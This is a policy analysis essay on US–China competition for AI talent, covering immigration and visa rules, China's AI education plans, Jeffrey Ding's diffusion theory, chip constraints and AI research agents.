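Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chair. In its final report of March 2021, the commission made an influential case for immigration, arguing that countries gain a strategic advantage by attracting skilled people, and that a researcher who leaves China for America strengthens the United States and weakens China. It proposed giving a green card, which grants permanent residence, to everyone who earns a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university. It also wanted to double the number of employment-based green cards and create new visas for entrepreneurs and people working on emerging technologies. The House of Representatives later passed a bill that would have exempted STEM PhDs from green card limits, but Congress dropped the provision before passing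 the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022.

The argument is strongest in computing, where temporary visa holders earned about 1,800 US doctorates in 2024. If 75% of them stay, the United States keeps nearly 1,400, more than the 1,103 computing graduates who were citizens or permanent residents. If the rate fell to South Korea's 50%, the United States would lose about 450 new computing PhDs a year, close to a fifth of all the new computing PhDs it can now expect to keep.

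Across all of science and engineering, about 11,000 foreign graduates a year stay in the United States for at least five years. The American totals already include them, so they don't close the gap with China, but losing them would make it much wider. *Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2026) describes international education as the main way the United States recruits and keeps highly skilled STEM workers. ITIF (2025) wants the government to focus on graduates from China, India and South Korea, who together make up more than half of STEM doctorate holders on temporary visas.

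In September 2026, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, who had earlier studied DeepSeek's staff, published a broader assessment with the Hoover Institution and Stanford, *The 2026 US Talent Report*. They treat people as harder to develop, stockpile or replace than other inputs, and warn that America's talent advantages over China are narrowing rapidly. Their DeepSeek work complicates the case for immigration, because a generous visa policy can't keep people who never applied for a visa. Hsiao (2026) writes in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* that visa curbs alone can't close the talent gap either.

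One reply to the advocates is that this edge depends on a rival. China supplied 36% of the visa holders who earned American science and engineering doctorates in 2017 to 2019, as well as many of the leading AI researchers at American institutions. Beijing could discourage students from leaving or offer them better jobs at home. That risk is a good reason to recruit more widely, but turning away the Chinese students who still want to come would cause the loss that critics fear.

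Other critics think that foreign recruitment has let the United States neglect its own students. ITIF (2020) reported that over ten years, computer science doctorates earned by foreign-born students grew by more than 75%, and those earned by domestic students by 5%. These growth rates don't show whether foreign students took places that Americans wanted or Americans preferred well-paid jobs straight after a first degree. Self (2024), in *United States Needs New Strategy to Recruit and Retain STEM Talent*, reported that a National Academies committee wanted a national strategy for recruiting abroad and also said the country was missing chances to develop talent at home. The two aims don't conflict much in practice, since new doctoral students take five years or more to graduate and the country needs researchers in the meantime.

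### The security case and the earlier restrictions

Supporters of restrictions worry more about the few graduates who might pass sensitive research to China's military than about the average graduate. High stay rates don't address this concern, because one person in the right laboratory could do a lot of damage, and people can share research without moving home. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) cites a September 2025 report in which the House committee on competition with China accused the Defense Department of failing to protect research it funds.

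President Trump acted on this concern in May 2020 with Proclamation 10043, which barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. The rule exempted undergraduates, and the Biden administration kept it. CSET estimated in 2021 that it could block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. Stay rates exclude these students because they never start an American degree.

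The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, affected people already in the country. It aimed to prosecute economic espionage, but several cases against academics were about whether they had disclosed Chinese funding or posts. Many of these cases failed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which prosecutors dropped all charges a year after his arrest. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

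Some evidence suggests that the prosecutions drove people away. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) used publication records to track scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States. About 900 left in 2010 and about 2,600 in 2021, with a marked acceleration after 2018. The pandemic and better jobs in China coincided with this increase, so the study can't attribute all of it to the prosecutions. Because the study covers all fields, its results are compatible with the small losses among the 100 AI researchers.

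American organisations continue to use the research of graduates who leave, which partly answers the fear that America trains scientists for other countries. Shvadron and colleagues found that American organisations made about 70% of the patent citations to work these graduates did before leaving. For work done after they left, the American share fell to 50%, still five times the share of the countries they had moved to. But patent citations can't measure theft or military use, the main concerns of those who support restrictions.

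### The rules since 2025

US policy became much stricter in 2025, at least formally. According to a paper published by the National Academies, the government cancelled many student visas, tried to stop Harvard from enrolling any international students, and announced that it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students. Trump later said that he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, which left applicants with little idea what to expect.

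Most of the legal fighting has concerned the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers that many foreign graduates need after their studies. In September 2025, Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B, up from a typical $2,000 to $5,000. On June 8, 2026, a federal judge ruled in favour of 20 states and struck down the fee as a tax Congress had never authorised. On July 24, an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

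In September 2026, Trump extended the $100,000 H-1B fee to September 21, 2027, as The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) reported, even though it was still blocked in court. The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rulemaking process, with comments due by September 24, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). This process includes the public consultation that the original order skipped, which was one of the order's weaknesses, but it doesn't settle whether the government may charge so much without Congress.

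The original fee matters less for new PhDs than the headlines suggest. ITIF argued that it discouraged companies from hiring foreign graduates, but Raymond notes that it doesn't apply to people already in the country on student visas. Few employers have paid it. The clearest reported effect is a 92% fall in H-1B registrations by large IT outsourcing firms, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026), but most AI researchers work elsewhere. The fee would do more harm to an American laboratory hiring directly from Beijing or London.

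The US government's aims have also become less clear. In its August 2026 science strategy, the White House promised to protect American research and to attract and keep "top-tier global talent" in fields that matter for national security. Graham (2026) pointed out in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* that the 2025 National Security Strategy had said global talent "undercuts American workers".

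### Fewer arrivals

The stay rates don't reflect any changes since 2025, because the latest survey recorded where people lived in February 2023. According to ITIF, a separate survey taken soon after the government began changing science funding in early 2025 found a 21-percentage-point drop in the share of early-career biomedical scientists who expected to remain in the United States. This is an early warning, but the survey asked about intentions in another field at an alarming time, and many of the respondents may have stayed.

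The evidence on arrivals is more worrying for the United States. The number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the latest year, according to a Stanford report that Rogelberg summarised. Arrivals had therefore already dropped by about 45% before that year. Incomplete records for the latest year could explain part of the steep fall, and the count covers scholars of all nationalities. More AI scholars were still arriving than leaving.

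The number of Chinese students in American bachelor's, master's and doctoral programmes fell by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2026, according to an analysis of State Department data cited by Huxiu. Visa refusals and the fear of them explain some of the fall. The pandemic and better universities and jobs in China also contributed, but nobody has measured how much each factor mattered. If doctoral enrolment has fallen as much as the total, the United States could keep 83% of its Chinese PhD graduates and still end up with nearly 30% fewer of them.

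## China's talent shortages and the argument that wide adoption matters more than elite researchers

Chinese students who stay in China instead of going to the United States strengthen its AI industry only if employers can use their skills. Chinese officials have complained about a lack of AI talent since 2017, even as the country's universities awarded more and more doctorates. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks a broad supply of skilled people matters more than the number of elite researchers, because a country gains most from a technology like AI when ordinary engineers throughout the economy can apply it.

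### Chinese policy since 2017

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The section on talent has no numerical targets, but it directed universities to set up AI majors and institutes and to admit more master's and doctoral students. Elsewhere, the plan described the supply of cutting-edge talent as "far from meeting demand".

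China's education ministry issued its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, translated by CSET, in April 2018. The plan asked universities to combine AI with subjects such as biology and law, exchange staff with companies and steadily raise enrolment. Universities were supposed to lead the development of a national pool of AI talent by 2030.

The ministry also approved a new AI major in 2018, and universities adopted it quickly. Ding (2023) reports in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* that 7% of respondents to a February 2021 survey of people in computer vision, including students, had studied the new major. He thought it was too early to judge the reforms. It is still too early to judge their effect on doctorates, because someone who started a four-year AI degree in 2019 would have graduated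 in 2023 and would be unlikely to finish a PhD before about 2027.

In March 2026, China's legislature passed the current five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. It promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that the plan also calls for closer links between policies on education, science, technology and talent.

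China's education ministry and four other agencies set out the details for universities in a separate document dated April 2, 2026, which CSET published in English as *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026). Under the plan, universities should make AI a foundational course, and all students are encouraged to learn about it. Vocational colleges should redesign older programmes and work with companies to train skilled AI workers. By 2030, China aims to train significantly more people in AI and to train them better, but the plan doesn't specify how large the improvement should be. It gives much more space to non-elite talent than the 2017 plan, which put high-end talent first.

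### What the shortage estimate counts

Ding reports in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China's human resources ministry has put the country's shortage at 5 million "AI talents". He doesn't say which jobs the ministry counted or how it arrived at the figure.

The five million missing workers can't mainly be researchers, because that is nearly 100 times the 51,000 AI researchers that Digital Science found in China. At the 2025 rate, Chinese universities would need 44 years to award that many doctorates across all subjects. The estimate only makes sense if most of the jobs involve building, adapting or running AI systems in ordinary organisations. Even then, it could include posts that companies would like to fill but can't afford, so it is better evidence of official concern than of the number of vacancies.

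Ding also reports that China has less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, but Digital Science finds that it has 3.6 times as many AI researchers. Both could be right. America's large software industry employs many people who use AI but never publish research, so counts of researchers would miss them.

A shortage on this scale can exist while people with doctorates struggle to find suitable work. In the Peking University study, about two-thirds of the doctoral graduates in the private sector had jobs that involved little or no research. A PhD in materials science may not prepare someone to adapt a language model for an insurance company, and the company may not need a researcher.

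Even students in the right field may lack practical experience. Ding cites a white paper by Zhejiang University and the technology company Baidu, which found that many Chinese universities lack the computing power and data to teach AI development properly. In 2019 China's state news agency listed weak technical exchange between universities and industry as one of five shortcomings in the country's AI talent system. Training more PhDs in the same way would do little to solve either problem.

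Recent policy suggests that the government also sees this mismatch. In March 2025 the education ministry began a programme to create at least 1,000 short "micro-majors" and 1,000 vocational courses in skills that companies want. The 2026 plan adds a national data platform to compare the supply of graduates with demand from employers.

### Recruiting from abroad

The 2017 plan also told officials to recruit leading foreign scientists in areas such as machine learning and self-driving vehicles. Officials could use existing schemes, including the Thousand Talents programme, or involve the scientists through joint projects and technical advice without asking them to move. More recently, China has added the visa for scientists and the large research grants. In October 2026, a New York Times article, which The Straits Times republished, described recruiting the world's best scientists as a national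 priority for China.

Few leading foreign AI researchers had moved to China by 2025. In the Carnegie Endowment's sample of 10,280 researchers, about 3% of those working in China, or roughly 125 people, had a first degree from another country. Some of them may be Chinese citizens who studied abroad. But China introduced the new measures over the two years to October 2026, so data from the 2025 conference is too early to show their full effect.

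IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports Damien Ma, the Carnegie study's lead author, as saying that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had risen in three years. This must mean their share of the American workforce, since a growing proportion of them work in China.

### Ding's argument for diffusion

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that analysts of national power pay too much attention to invention. Ding distinguishes a country's ability to invent new technology from its diffusion capacity, the ability to spread a technology through the whole economy.

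Ding's argument depends on AI being a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in many industries and needs further inventions in those industries before it raises productivity. Electricity, for example, did so after firms had reorganised factories and developed new appliances. This process can take decades, which gives other countries time to catch up with the one that invented the technology. Knowledge also spreads between countries. Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity gains in a group of rich countries came from ideas that originated abroad.

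If most countries can obtain a technology, the advantage goes to the one that adapts it to the most workplaces. That takes many competent engineers, so Ding cares most about education that widens the base of engineering skills. In an interview with Kuo (2025) in *Transcript*, he said that leadership depends less on brilliant Silicon Valleys than on good channels between them and places like Iowa City.

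The evidence comes mainly from the economic history in Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) summarise and criticise his cases in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In Britain, trade associations that connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes that taught in the evenings, helped machinery spread through industry. Germany made celebrated advances in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, while American companies spread computers more widely through the economy.

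Ding thinks China has a "diffusion deficit", as the Soviet Union did when foreign analysts overrated it because of its strong research. He supported this with several measures in two 2023 testimonies, the second of which was *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023).

| Measure in Ding's testimonies | Date of data | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average world rank on innovation indicators | 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
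| Average world rank on diffusion indicators | 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Universities that meet a baseline for AI education | 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |
| World rank for access to and use of digital technology | 2017 | 83 | 16 |
| Share of firms using cloud computing | 2018 | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% |

For the first two rows, Ding sorted the indicators in a well-known index of national innovation into two groups, innovation and diffusion. Research spending by a country's top three companies counts as innovation, for instance, and links between businesses and universities count as diffusion. The result depends partly on how he sorted them, but a gap of 20 places is large.

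The university comparison is the most relevant to PhDs. A university meets the baseline if it employs at least one researcher who has published a paper at a leading AI conference. This is a low bar for research and an odd one for teaching, since one person's paper is weak evidence of what most students learn.

The comparison also counts universities without adjusting for their size. If each of the 29 Chinese universities trained about five and a half times as many AI engineers as each of the 159 American ones, the two countries would produce the same number. A gap that big is unlikely, but China concentrates much of its doctoral training in a few dozen elite universities.

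### How the argument has held up

All these measures predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and some of the related evidence has since shifted in China's favour. In 2023 Ding argued that conference papers were a better guide to top AI talent than journal articles, and that America had long led in them. By 2025 more NeurIPS authors worked in China than in the United States. The number of Chinese universities that meet his baseline has almost certainly risen too, but by less than the number of Chinese papers if a few institutions wrote most of those papers.

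In the September 2023 testimony, Ding also repeated an earlier judgement that China trailed in large language models by "years, not months". By December 2025 Jensen Huang put the gap at about six months. But Ding's main claim is that China is slow to put research to use, which can be true even if it has caught up quickly in research.

The evidence for that claim is also too old to show which country uses AI more widely in 2026. A 2020 report found that fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese companies had begun using data-based predictions to improve their business. In 2023 the Chinese technology site Leiphone described an "impassable chasm" between large AI models and their use in industry. It blamed high costs and the poor performance of general models on specialised tasks, among other things. Chinese models have improved a lot since then, so these obstacles should be smaller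 now.

Adoption was slow in the United States too. Ding cites an April 2024 survey in which just 7% of Americans used ChatGPT every day. He still believed that implementation matters more than innovation in December 2025, when Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) summarised his view.

Some of the barriers he describes in China wouldn't be removed by training more engineers. Censorship makes it risky for companies to offer chatbots that can write about any subject. Rules on where firms may store data make some cloud services hard to use, and large state-owned companies have been reluctant to let outsiders host their data.

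Still, a large supply of engineers could favour China even under Ding's theory. His objection to counts of Chinese graduates is about the graduates' quality, so if the new university and vocational courses are good enough, China will have the broad base that he considers decisive. The lead in PhDs would be only a small part of this advantage, because most people who adapt AI for a business don't need a doctorate. PhDs would matter mainly as their teachers.

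David Kang, a contributor to the roundtable on Ding's book, also thinks size helps China. He argues that Japan, with far fewer people than the United States, was never likely to match its economy, whereas China could do so with a quarter of American output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that a large population costs a lot to support. He puts China's economy at about 65% of America's, below Japan's peak of 71%.

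### Whether frontier research could decide the contest

Ding limits his theory to long-run economic growth. He accepts that invention may matter more for military power, prestige and control of supply chains. If leading in AI means having the most capable models or weapons, elite researchers deserve more weight than they have in his theory.

Daniel Drezner, another contributor, argues that the theory is better at explaining the past than predicting the future. General-purpose technologies are hard to identify in advance, and their effects can take decades to appear. The theory therefore gives little guidance on a contest that governments expect to settle within a few years.

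AI may also spread differently from earlier technologies. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether it could replace workers so fast that it drives its own spread by self-replicating. Companies can already use AI to write the software that brings AI into their business, whereas nobody could use one steam engine to design and install the next. If that becomes the normal way to adopt AI, a country will need fewer engineers to spread it. Model quality and computing power would matter more, and China's large workforce and the broad base of software engineers that Ding credits to America would be smaller advantages.

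### Computing power

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a laboratory doubles its staff but keeps the same number of chips, each person can run only half as many experiments. Extra staff may still choose better experiments or write more efficient code, but each new hire adds less as more people share the same chips.

Chinese laboratories have depended heavily on American chips. In research published in April 2023, Ding and Jenny Xiao found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese ones. One of the three, Huawei's PanGu-α, appears to have been trained with much less computing power than is good practice.

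DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that the current five-year plan is the first since the United States and its partners restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, reports in its *China Bulletin* (2026) that Beijing has also pressed Chinese laboratories to use domestic hardware. That may eventually build up China's chip industry, but it could leave researchers with weaker machines in the meantime.

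The same bulletin says that Moonshot and two other leading Chinese laboratories face accusations of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Distillation takes far fewer resources than independent discovery. If the accusations are true, China's rapid progress is partly due to other laboratories' models, and is weaker evidence that having more researchers gives it an edge.

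Universities are short of computing power as well. The 2026 education plan proposes a national platform to pool computing resources for schools and universities. This would help students get practical experience, but it wouldn't by itself increase the country's total supply of chips.

### AI that does research

AI systems now do some of the work that laboratories hire researchers to do. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday. OpenAI said the agents could handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

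That isn't the same as giving every researcher three more colleagues. The newsletter The Rundown AI noted that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments than before, but they had more computing power, so it is hard to know how much the agents contributed.

The Rundown AI also noted that OpenAI's success rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, and that the company described its own work without a controlled comparison against competitors. The figures can't show how many researchers a laboratory could replace with agents.

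Even so, research agents could quite quickly weaken the argument that China's numbers give it an advantage. China had about 1.2 NeurIPS authors for every one in the United States in 2025. If agents made each American researcher 20% more productive than a Chinese one, they would cancel out that lead. If Chinese laboratories had nothing similar, the more than three agent-workdays at OpenAI would need to be worth only about a fifth of a human workday to have this effect.

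But Chinese laboratories also have capable models. If agents raise productivity by the same proportion in both countries, China keeps its lead in research work, and its larger workforce gains more in total. American laboratories would pull ahead only if they had better agents or could run more of them. The Rundown AI notes that companies that build frontier models can use them internally, which gives the leading laboratories an early advantage. Running agents at scale takes a lot of computing power, so a shortage of chips would limit the work of China's agents as well as its human researchers.
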